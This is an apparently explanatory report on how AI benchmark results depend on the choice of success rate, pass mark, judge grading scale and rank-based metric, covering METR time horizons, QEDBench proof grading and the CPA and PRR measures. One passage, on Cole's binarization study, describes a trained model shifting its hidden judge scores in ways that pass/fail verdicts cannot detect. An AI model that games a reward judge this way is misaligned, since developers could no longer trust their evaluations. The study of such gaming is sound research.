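Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207. The choice of success rate therefore greatly affected the length of the horizons but barely affected how fast they grew. With a 207-day doubling time, a four- to sixfold gap means that models reach a given horizon at 80% reliability about 14 to 18 months after they reach it at 50%.

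The two doubling times are weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. If every model's curve has the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. The close match shows that slopes did not change much as models improved. METR (2026) warned in a January note that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the same two parameters determine both. Doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, since the extra successes make the fitted curve shallower.

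The same problem can affect the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing them allowed a steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

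Different slopes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6, and model B has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1.0:

| Success rate | Model A's horizon | Model B's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 101 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 58% | 5.7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 80% | 1.0 hour | 2.0 hours |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 53 minutes |

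In the 80% row, model A's horizon is 10 × 0.25^(1/0.6) = 0.99 hours and model B's is 8 × 0.25 = 2 hours. The curves cross at a task length of 5.7 hours, where both models succeed 58% of the time. Model B is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks, and model A on longer ones. Two logistic curves with different slopes cross exactly once, as do the cumulative curves of two normal distributions with different spreads.

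Which ranking matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who can easily check the results and try again may prefer model A for long tasks. But if a two-hour job must be done correctly the first time, model B is the better choice, because it would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 72% for model A.

In METR's published figures, xAI's Grok 4 ranks above o3 at a 50% success rate but below it at 80%. The forum user tdo (2025) listed the results in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. At 50%, Grok 4 had held the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the previous record of 20 minutes, so Grok 4 was behind both. GPT-5 led on both measures, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

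That reversal may not reflect a real difference in reliability. METR calculated those figures before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow and had generally lowered 80% horizons. Estimating a separate slope for every model also adds noise. When METR tested various curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted the results best. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope did better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

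With a shared slope, the curves of two models never cross, so models rank the same at 50% and 80%. This rules out reversals by assumption, even if some are real. The method's better predictions suggest that most of the differences between the fitted slopes are noise, but not that every model has the same slope. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80% with the shared slope, compared with 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes with its own. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are therefore less certain than the exact figures suggest.

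Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the slope. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes if its slope were 1.0, but only about 20 seconds if it were 0.6. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Levels, rankings and the trend

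The exponential trend is the most secure finding. A change in method that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the assumed task times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

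That reanalysis varied the human times and kept the pass marks, so it doesn't directly test either of METR's two choices. There is strong evidence that the trend holds when 50% is changed to 80% for models up to early 2025. The evidence on pass marks is weaker because Kwa and colleagues suspect that graded scoring makes the trend too steep. Growth is rapid with either kind of scoring, but its exact rate is less certain.

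The choice of tasks affects estimates of recent growth more than estimates of long-run growth. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, METR (2026) found almost the same doubling time since 2019, 196 days with both the old and new tasks. For growth since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

The horizon lengths themselves are much less secure. Changing how tasks were scored moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by more than a factor of two, and changing the required success rate moved most models' horizons by a factor of four to six. A horizon of "two hours" therefore means little unless the success rate and pass mark are given with it. Measuring horizons in human time can also mislead. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found little increase between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes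 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Large gaps between models are less likely than small ones to disappear when the tasks or the success rate change. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 2.4 times as long with all the tasks included. If removing the public tasks changed the horizon of Opus 4.5 little, as METR found for most models, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would still be about 1.4 times as long. Separate confidence intervals can understate the evidence for such a lead, because models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy selection raises all their horizons together. But an 18-minute lead like that of Grok 4 over o3 is too small to remain when the success rate changes.

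By 2026, the 228-task suite had too few difficult tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and finds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At the original doubling time of 207 days, o3's horizon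 of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about 13 hours by the date of the update.

Errors in the level of the time horizon matter less for forecasts when growth is faster. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by only about four months. Such errors matter more to a developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a fixed horizon, because the choice of pass mark or success rate could decide whether a model ready for release needs them.

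## Partial credit and judge grades: proofs, relevance labels and rubric verdicts

METR's pass marks apply to scores that a program calculates. Programs cannot reliably score a proof written in ordinary prose or decide how relevant a search result is, so a person or an LLM judge usually picks a grade from a short ordered list. An evaluator can average these grades or count how many reach a pass mark. The evaluator can also ask the judge directly for a pass or fail verdict, which can give a different result from applying a pass mark to the judge's grades.

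### QEDBench's six marks

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems in ten areas of mathematics. The models included Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which have newer successors. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven LLM judges then marked the same proofs on the same scale:

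| Mark | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct | pass |
| 0.9 | Correct except for one oversight, such as an unexplained detail | pass |
| 0.75 | Nearly correct, with one isolated error | fail |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or one that affects later steps | fail |
| 0.25 | Serious errors throughout, or an early one that ruins the rest | fail |
| 0 | Completely wrong or missing | fail |

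The cut-off separates proofs that leave something unexplained from proofs that get something wrong, and the two can be hard to tell apart. One problem concerns a network in which every set of exactly half the points has many neighbours. A proof might apply this fact to a larger set, which works only because the larger set contains a set of exactly half the points. Under the marking instructions, the proof gets 0.9 if the writer seems to know this and 0.75 if the writer seems to think the fact covers larger sets directly. Two proofs with almost the same text could therefore fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

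The experts gave an average mark of 0.795 and passed 67.7% of the proofs. Both measures put Gemini 3.0 Pro (0.91 and 86.4%) ahead of GPT-5 Pro (0.84 and 76.8%), but the measures can give very different impressions of a weaker result. On the 19 graph theory problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 but passed only three. Its marks total about 9.5, and the three passes account for at most 3 of that, so at least two-thirds of its credit came from proofs that failed.

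### How judges and experts differ

Most of the judges graded more generously than the experts. The closest match to the experts depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, at 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 74.1%. GPT-5.2 Pro had the closest average mark, at 0.830.

The published error rates explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. Converting these figures to shares of all the proofs, and working out the missing figures for the other judges from their pass rates, gives:

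| Judge | Pass rate | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 12.8% | 8.3% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 24.2% | 1.7% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds, but more of DeepSeek-V3's errors cancelled out, so a judge's overall pass rate is a poor test of whether it passes the right proofs.

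The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 too low, apparently because experts accept standard steps that some judges require to be written out. Moving a judge's cut-off for the whole benchmark could not correct both errors, because a stricter cut-off would reduce the errors in combinatorics but increase them in complex analysis.

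To check whether the six-mark scale had caused the leniency, Gonzalez and colleagues asked the judges for only a pass or a fail. The lenient judges stayed lenient, and Llama 4 Maverick still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. The paper gives no figures for this test, so the degree of leniency may have changed. In other runs, where judges wrote comments as well as marks, they often described a serious flaw but still gave the proof a passing or overly generous mark.

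Stricter instructions that penalised using advanced theorems without proof did not help much either. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had not marked by those stricter rules, so the lower correlation is not necessarily a failure.

LLM judges can also be too strict, and changing their instructions can help. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota, 2026) tested six LLM set-ups on grading an undergraduate exam and found that they sometimes deducted too much for partly correct reasoning. Telling them to be liberal with partial credit reduced the average error for every model family.

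### Average marks and full marks

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. At least two expert referees graded each proof, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. At least one system produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems, or nine if "major revisions" also counts as a pass.

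The first three problems show how the cut-off affects a comparison of three systems. For the averages below, flawless counts as 3, minor revisions as 2, major revisions as 1 and rejection as 0:

| System | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average | Passes | Flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | minor | minor | minor | 2.00 | 3 | 0 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | minor | minor | reject | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
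| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | minor | minor | reject | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

ProofCouncil has the highest average score and the most passes, but all three systems score zero if only flawless proofs count. Three problems are far too few for a reliable ranking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on a platform for testing models on mathematics, warns that even the platform's proof contests, with 6 to 12 problems each, are too small to compare models reliably.

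Referees also had to judge whether an error called for a minor or a major revision. When in doubt, they had to decide whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without checking the correction themselves. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported scores as ranges because some proofs were close to this boundary. ProofCouncil got "six or seven" problems right and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five", so the gap between them could be one to three problems.

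"Minor revisions" also covered correct proofs with bad citations. Two of the proofs that passed on Problem 2 closely followed a published paper without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably reject one of them immediately if a person had submitted it. A cut-off that required a publishable proof could therefore give different results from one that required only correct mathematics.

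The marks from ELMO (2026), a proof contest for human contestants, contain a full reversal. The organisers published how many of the 37 contestants got each mark from 0 to 7. The comparison here is between two problems, but the arithmetic would be the same for two models:

| | Problem 2 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark of 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mark of 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Mark of 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Mark of 3 | 6 | 1 |
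| Mark of 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Mark of 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Average mark | 140/37 = 3.78 | 102/37 = 2.76 |
| Marks of 6 or more | 14 | 12 |
| Full marks | 8 | 11 |

Problem 2 looks easier by average mark and at every cut-off from 1 to 6, but Problem 5 looks easier if only full marks count. Most contestants got either full marks or almost nothing on Problem 5, while many got partial credit on Problem 2. Problem 5's lead of three contestants at full marks could be due to chance. Still, the table shows that moving the cut-off from nearly full marks to full marks can reverse a ranking.

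### Asking for a verdict or cutting a grade

An evaluator who wants yes-or-no labels can ask for them directly or ask for grades and apply a cut-off. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods with four small open models. The models judged whether passages were relevant to search queries from two standard collections, dated 2019 and 2020. Human assessors had already graded the passages from 0 to 3.

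In one test, the models labelled each passage "non-relevant" or "relevant". In the other, they chose between "non-relevant" (0), "related" (1), "highly relevant" (2) and "perfectly relevant" (3). A model overrates a passage when it gives a higher label than the human assessor did:

| Model | Overrated, yes or no, 2019 | Overrated, four grades, 2019 | Overrated, yes or no, 2020 | Overrated, four grades, 2020 |
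|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.8% | 49.7% | 18.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen | 20.6% | 47.0% | 23.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral | 21.5% | 54.2% | 22.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma | 37.8% | 61.8% | 44.8% | 66.5% |

A four-grade scale creates more ways to overrate than a yes-or-no verdict does, which makes overrating look much more common. For example, giving a 3 to a passage that deserves a 2 counts as an error, although both grades mean that the passage is relevant. For a fairer comparison, Yu and colleagues applied the collections' usual cut-off, which counts 2 and 3 as relevant. The models then overrated fewer passages than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts directly. The paper does not report the size of the difference.

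The label "related" may explain this result. Suppose the query is "do goldfish grow" and a passage discusses what to feed goldfish. A yes-or-no question leaves the cut-off for relevance to the model, which may call the passage relevant. With four grades, the model can choose "related", which falls below the cut-off set by the evaluator.

The type of label also affected which model overrated the fewest passages. In both years, it was Llama with yes-or-no labels and Qwen with four grades. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger judges. But as in the QEDBench test, removing the intermediate grades did not eliminate leniency.

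### A verdict as a hidden score

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, analyses what verdicts leave out. The paper models a judge as if it gave each answer a hidden score and passed the answers whose score exceeds a cut-off, τ. Only the verdict is visible. Now suppose that every score moves away from the cut-off, or towards it, in proportion to its distance:

new score = τ + d × (old score − τ)

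If d is positive, every answer stays on the same side of τ, so no verdict changes. For example, take three answers, a cut-off of 0.8 and a stretch of d = 2. The hidden scale has no upper or lower limit. The last two columns add a second cut-off at 0.5, so that the judge can also report "partly met":

| Answer | Old score | New score | Old and new verdict | Old grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
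| a | 0.9 | 1.0 | pass | met | met |
| b | 0.6 | 0.4 | fail | partly met | not met |
| c | 0.3 | −0.2 | fail | not met | not met |

The average hidden score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but the verdicts stay the same. The third grade shows the change because answer b crosses the second cut-off, but it doesn't show that answer c also got worse.

With many answers and normally distributed (Gaussian) scores, the third grade reveals more. As with the school tests, a pass rate gives only the distance between the average and the cut-off in standard deviations, so two very different models can have the same one:

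| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average hidden score | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share above 0.8 (met) | 16% | 16% |
| Share above 0.5 (met or partly met) | 50% | 98% |

With the second cut-off, we can recover both the average and the spread. For model A, the 16% pass rate puts 0.8 one standard deviation above the average, and the 50% share puts 0.5 at the average, so the 0.3 gap between the cut-offs is one standard deviation. For model B, the same gap covers three standard deviations, so its standard deviation is 0.1. Cole proves in general that if scores are Gaussian and the cut-offs stay fixed, a second cut-off rules out any stretching of the scores that would otherwise go unnoticed.

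Without the Gaussian assumption, a third grade helps less, because scores can still change in any way that keeps each answer between the same cut-offs, as answer c's score did. More grades limit such changes further but never rule them out.

Cole is concerned about training, where developers often reward a model for each verdict it passes. A model could learn to change its hidden scores in ways that the verdicts don't show. To test the theory, Cole trained a small Qwen model with rewards from a larger Qwen judge, which scored answers to mathematics and science questions on seven criteria. Cole then fitted the Gaussian model to the scores and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, in 14 cases. None changed the verdicts. With three grades, a test given both score distributions would have detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers.

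This confirms the mathematics more than it shows a practical danger, because Cole created the stretches artificially. Searches found no naturally occurring change that the verdicts would miss completely. The model of ordinary improvement also fitted the mathematics and science results only roughly, and on health questions it predicted the changes in grades less accurately than assuming no change.

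Even with finer grades, a judge may mistake a confident style for competence. A model that adopts this style may then score higher on every criterion, in the same pattern as if it had improved. In one constructed case, two versions of a model had identical grade distributions on all seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Cole therefore recommends keeping at least three grades and checking the results against evidence that does not come from the judge.

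### Wins, losses and ties

Judges can also compare two answers instead of marking each one. If ties are allowed, there are three ordered outcomes, and an evaluator who wants a single percentage has to decide how much credit to give a tie.

In GDPval, an OpenAI test, experts compare a model's work with that of an industry professional. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the share of "wins or ties", which was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5.5's tie rate were more than 1.9 percentage points above GPT-5.4's, it would be behind GPT-5.4 on wins alone.

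The same uncertainty affects comparisons over time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%. Losses therefore fell from 29.1% with GPT-5.2 to 17.0% with GPT-5.4, but the figures don't show how many of those losses became wins and how many became ties.

Counting ties as successes also means that a score of 50% no longer represents equality with the professionals. If a model won 25% of comparisons, tied 50% and lost 25%, the model and the professionals would each score 75% on "wins or ties". If ties were worth half a win, each would score 50%.

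Yu and colleagues' relevance study gives enough detail to calculate the effect. Each model had to pick the more relevant of two passages, and did so twice, with the passages in a different order each time. The study counted a correct result if the model picked the better passage both times, a wrong one if it picked the worse passage both times, and a tie if it changed its mind. These are the results for the 2019 collection:

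| Model | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Correct plus half of ties | Correct plus all ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 73.6% | 89.5% |
| Mistral | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 74.3% | 92.1% |
| Qwen | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 73.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 72.2% | 94.1% |

Llama leads when a tie is worth less than about 0.30 of a correct result, Mistral leads between 0.30 and 0.60, and Qwen leads above that. Llama drops to last place when ties count as much as correct results. Gemma can never lead because Qwen has both more correct results and more ties.

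A tie here means that the model's choice changed when the passages were reordered, so it was right once and wrong once. "Correct plus half of ties" is therefore its accuracy over all the individual choices. On that measure, the four models are within about two percentage points of each other. The larger differences in the other columns mostly reflect how often the order of the passages changed a model's choice. A tie in GDPval is instead a judgement that two pieces of work are about equally good.

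### When partial credit helps

Keeping the marks helps most when many answers are partly right. Gonzalez and colleagues found that models often averaged around 0.88 in analysis (the theory behind calculus) despite lower pass rates, because many proofs got 0.75. A developer who saw only that these proofs had failed could not tell them from worthless ones. An evaluator can also use the marks to calculate a pass rate at any cut-off later, but can't recover them from a pass rate.

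However, an average includes every error the judge makes, even on answers that are nowhere near passing. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an LLM judge with no reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs 1.7 marks too many on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. The same error would give a model whose proofs were all worthless an average of 24% instead of zero. With a pass mark of 6, such errors would rarely turn a worthless proof into a pass.

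A small grading error near the pass mark can change a pass rate more than an average. If a QEDBench judge gives a proof 0.9 instead of 0.75, the proof counts for 0.15 more in the average but a full point more in the pass rate. A pass rate is therefore more reliable than an average when a judge mostly misgrades very weak answers, but less reliable when it mostly misgrades borderline ones. *RefGrader* (2025) found that LLM judges were too generous mainly to proofs that deserved between 0 and 3 out of 7, which is a reason to use a high pass mark. But the QEDBench judges passed many proofs that experts had failed, so a pass mark does not always remove the effect of generous grading.

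Partial credit is also harder to define than full credit. *RefGrader* notes that an LLM grader may be unable to solve a problem using the approach a proof attempts, even if it can solve it another way. It is then unclear how much partial credit is fair, although graders should still agree that an incomplete attempt does not prove the result. The spacing of the scale also matters, as it does for the rank-calibration error. If QEDBench gave "nearly correct, with one isolated error" a mark of 0.6 instead of 0.75, averages would fall but no pass rate would change.

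Some judges hardly use the middle of the scale. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) found that a GPT model spread its marks widely, while a Gemini model gave mostly very low or very high ones. Giving a judge like the Gemini model more grades to choose from would add little information, although its few middling marks might still identify borderline answers.

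A common compromise is to split the task into many small yes-or-no criteria and add up the results. An answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.7, and each verdict has a fairly clear meaning. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works well for checking whether a piece of evidence is present but badly for judging the quality of a recommendation. The paper's experiments do not settle the question. Simple yes-or-no scoring matched a human ranking of financial research systems as well as a version that gave some criteria extra weight or penalties, both with a correlation of 0.88, and a smaller test of ordered grades had mixed results.

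A pass/fail verdict is easiest to justify when partial success is worth nothing. If a mathematician wants to build on a theorem, one real error can make the proof useless, so a pass mark of 0.9 is appropriate. The average mark is more informative if the mathematician wants a draft to repair.

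## Measures that use every cut-off: patient survival, weather forecasts and answer quality

An evaluator who cannot justify any single cut-off can use all of them. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2021) developed this approach for numerical outcomes such as survival time and rainfall, which researchers often split into two categories.

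### Two blood markers in a liver-disease trial

Gneiting and Walz's first case is a drug trial that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, ran between 1974 and 1984 for patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic and fatal liver disease. Blood levels of albumin and bilirubin help to predict how long a patient will live, and high albumin and low bilirubin both indicate an earlier stage of the disease. Gneiting and Walz excluded patients whose survival time was not fully known, which left 161 with 156 different survival times.

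They first cut survival at 1,462 days, the recorded time closest to four years. Bilirubin then had an AUROC of 0.77 for telling the longer survivors from the rest, and albumin had 0.73. When they combined the results for every possible cut-off, albumin led by 0.73 to 0.71. (One sentence in the paper gives bilirubin's combined score as 0.77, but the figure shows 0.71, and only 0.71 fits the paper's statement that the order reversed.)

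This is weak evidence that albumin is the better marker, because with 161 patients each combined score has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and leaving out patients who outlived the study could bias the comparison towards either marker. But both comparisons used the same patients and blood tests, so the reversal comes entirely from how the researchers treated survival time.

### From a ROC movie to a single number

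The combined score is called the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA). Gneiting and Walz build it in three steps:

1. Draw a ROC curve for every possible cut-off. The 156 survival times allow 155 cut-offs, and showing the curves in order gives a "ROC movie" with one frame for each.
2. Average the curves. At each false-alarm rate, take a weighted average of the hit rates on all the curves. The result is the universal ROC curve.
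3. Measure the area under the universal curve. This area is the CPA, and it equals the average of the AUROC values with the same weights.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018) proved in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that any curve that never falls and joins the bottom-left corner of the plot to the top-right is a possible ROC curve, so averaging the curves is legitimate. However, a point on the universal curve does not correspond to one decision threshold, because the marker level that gives a 10% false-alarm rate for one-year survival will usually give a different rate for four-year survival.

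The weight of each cut-off depends on how evenly it splits the cases:

weight = (cases below × cases at or above) ÷ (sum of this product over all cut-offs)

If all n outcomes are different, a cut-off with c cases below it has a weight of 6c(n − c) ÷ [n(n² − 1)], which is largest in the middle of the data. In a large sample, the middle half of the cut-offs gets 69% of the total weight, and the cut-offs that fewer than a tenth of cases pass together get less than 3%.

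One reason for these weights is that the product in the formula is the number of pairs that AUROC uses at that cut-off. CPA therefore adds up the correctly ordered pairs at every cut-off and divides by the total number of pairs across all cut-offs. A pair of patients ten places apart in order of survival counts ten times, once for each cut-off between them, while a pair of neighbours counts once. Gneiting and Walz argue that ordering distant pairs correctly usually matters more in practice.

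Their other reason is symmetry, meaning that if there are no ties, the score should stay the same when the marker and the outcome swap roles. With equal weights, the score can change. Suppose four patients have survival ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and marker ranks of 2, 3, 1 and 4. The AUROC values at the three cut-offs are 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which average 0.72. After swapping the roles, they are 0.33, 0.75 and 1.00, which average 0.69. With CPA's weights of 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10, the score is 0.70 both ways.

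### Spearman's correlation and the C index

If the outcome has only two classes, there is one cut-off and CPA equals AUROC. If no two outcomes are the same, CPA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. A CPA of 0.5 therefore means no rank correlation, and 1 means perfect order.

The C index, which medical researchers often use for survival data, is simpler. It is the share of pairs with different outcomes that the marker ranks correctly, with ties in the marker counting as half. Every pair counts equally, however far apart the outcomes are. The C index also equals AUROC when there are two classes, but without ties it corresponds to Kendall's τ rather than Spearman's rank correlation.

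The two measures usually give similar rankings, but they respond differently to the number of grades. For normally distributed scores, the formulas in Gneiting and Walz's paper give:

| Correlation between marker and outcome | Both measures, outcome cut at the median | CPA, uncut outcome | C index, uncut outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

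Replacing a judge's pass/fail verdicts with a fine scale could lower an uncertainty method's C index from 0.73 to 0.67 without any change in the method. The finer scale adds many pairs of nearly equal answers, which are hard to order. CPA gives these pairs little weight, so it hardly changes.

### The six answers again

The six answers from the start of this report show what an average over cut-offs can hide. Method A was better at separating middling answers from bad ones, and method B was better at separating good answers from middling ones. Since all six grades are different, the weights are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 out of 35:

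| Cut-off τ | Weight | Method A, correct pairs | Method B, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5/35 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 8/35 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.55 | 9/35 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 0.8 | 8/35 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.95 | 5/35 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 35/35 | 27 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

Both methods have a CPA of 27/35, or 0.77. They also tie on the C index, with 11 of 15 pairs correct. However, each has an AUROC of 1.0 at a cut-off where the other does no better than chance, a difference that these two scores don't show.

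The tie also depends on the weights. An evaluator could instead weight every point on the grading scale equally, so that the gap between grades of 0.2 and 0.5 counts three times as much as the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. Method A would then lead by 0.79 to 0.75.

CPA's weights change with the mix of answers. Suppose the test included a seventh answer graded 0.3, and both methods ranked it just ahead of e. Method A would lead by 0.86 to 0.73, because method B would wrongly rank the new answer above c and d. When a benchmark has more poor answers, CPA gives more weight to separating poor answers from middling ones, whether or not users care about that difference.

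When many answers have the same grade, evaluators must also choose how to measure the distance between grades. CPA counts the steps from one distinct grade to the next, even if very few answers have the grades in between. Suppose 40 of 100 answers score 0, 50 score 1, and the other ten all have different grades between 0 and 1. The nine cut-offs that separate those ten answers from each other get 82% of CPA's weight. The coefficient of monotone association, which Walz and colleagues developed later and used in their TriviaQA reanalysis, measures distance by rank and gives the same cut-offs only 16%. Measuring by rank seems more sensible for short answers, where most word-overlap scores are close to 0 or 1.

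### Weather forecasts and the size of errors

Gneiting and Walz also applied CPA to rainfall forecasts for Europe in 2018. They compared the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with a "persistence" forecast, which repeats the latest observation. For forecasts five days ahead, the physics-based model had a CPA of 0.89 and the persistence forecast had 0.67. The data contained over 20 million forecasts and 35,993 different amounts of rain, so they showed only 401 frames of the ROC movie.

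They then turned to WeatherBench, a benchmark for comparing physics-based forecasts with forecasts from models trained on data. The task was to predict the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, three days ahead. The European Centre's model had the lowest root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in degrees, at every latitude. A neural network beat linear regression outside the tropics. These results are a poor guide to current systems because data-driven forecasting has improved enormously since then.

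The weather forecasts are more useful for comparing the measures. Near the equator, every forecast had a small error in degrees but a low coefficient of predictive ability (CPA). Temperatures there vary little from day to day, so even a poor forecast is never far off, but it may fail to show which days will be warmer. CPA detects this failure because it is based on ranks and ignores the size of the errors.

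Ignoring size can also be a weakness. A forecast that is always 10 degrees too warm has a perfect CPA, because it puts the days in the right order. Gneiting and Walz therefore describe CPA as a measure of potential predictive ability and recommend reporting it alongside a measure of error size.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) uses the size of each grade and needs no cut-off. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used it to compare uncertainty methods on question answering, translation and summarisation, partly because they wanted to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. They also considered rank correlation, but it doesn't show how much a system's answers improve when the system withholds the doubtful ones.

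The calculation has three steps:

1. Grade every answer.
2. Remove the most uncertain answers first, as for the accuracy–rejection curve in the TriviaQA study, but plot the average grade of the rest instead of their accuracy. Measure the area under the curve.
3. Find the same area for a random order and for a perfect order, which removes the worst answers first.

PRR = (method's area − random area) ÷ (perfect area − random area)

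A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. Subtracting the random area addresses Huang and colleagues' objection that a good model makes any method look good on this kind of curve.

For the six answers, the average grades are:

| Answers removed | Perfect order | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
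| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Area (average of the rows) | 0.784 | 0.629 | 0.708 |

A random order averages 0.533 throughout. Method A's PRR is therefore 0.096/0.251 = 0.38 and method B's is 0.175/0.251 = 0.70, although both have the same CPA.

Method B scores higher because PRR depends mostly on the quality of the most confident answers. The single most confident answer is part of all six averages and is the only one in the last, so it carries 41% of the weight in the area, compared with 3% for the least confident answer. In a large test, the most confident tenth of the answers carries about a third of the weight, and the least confident half only 15%.

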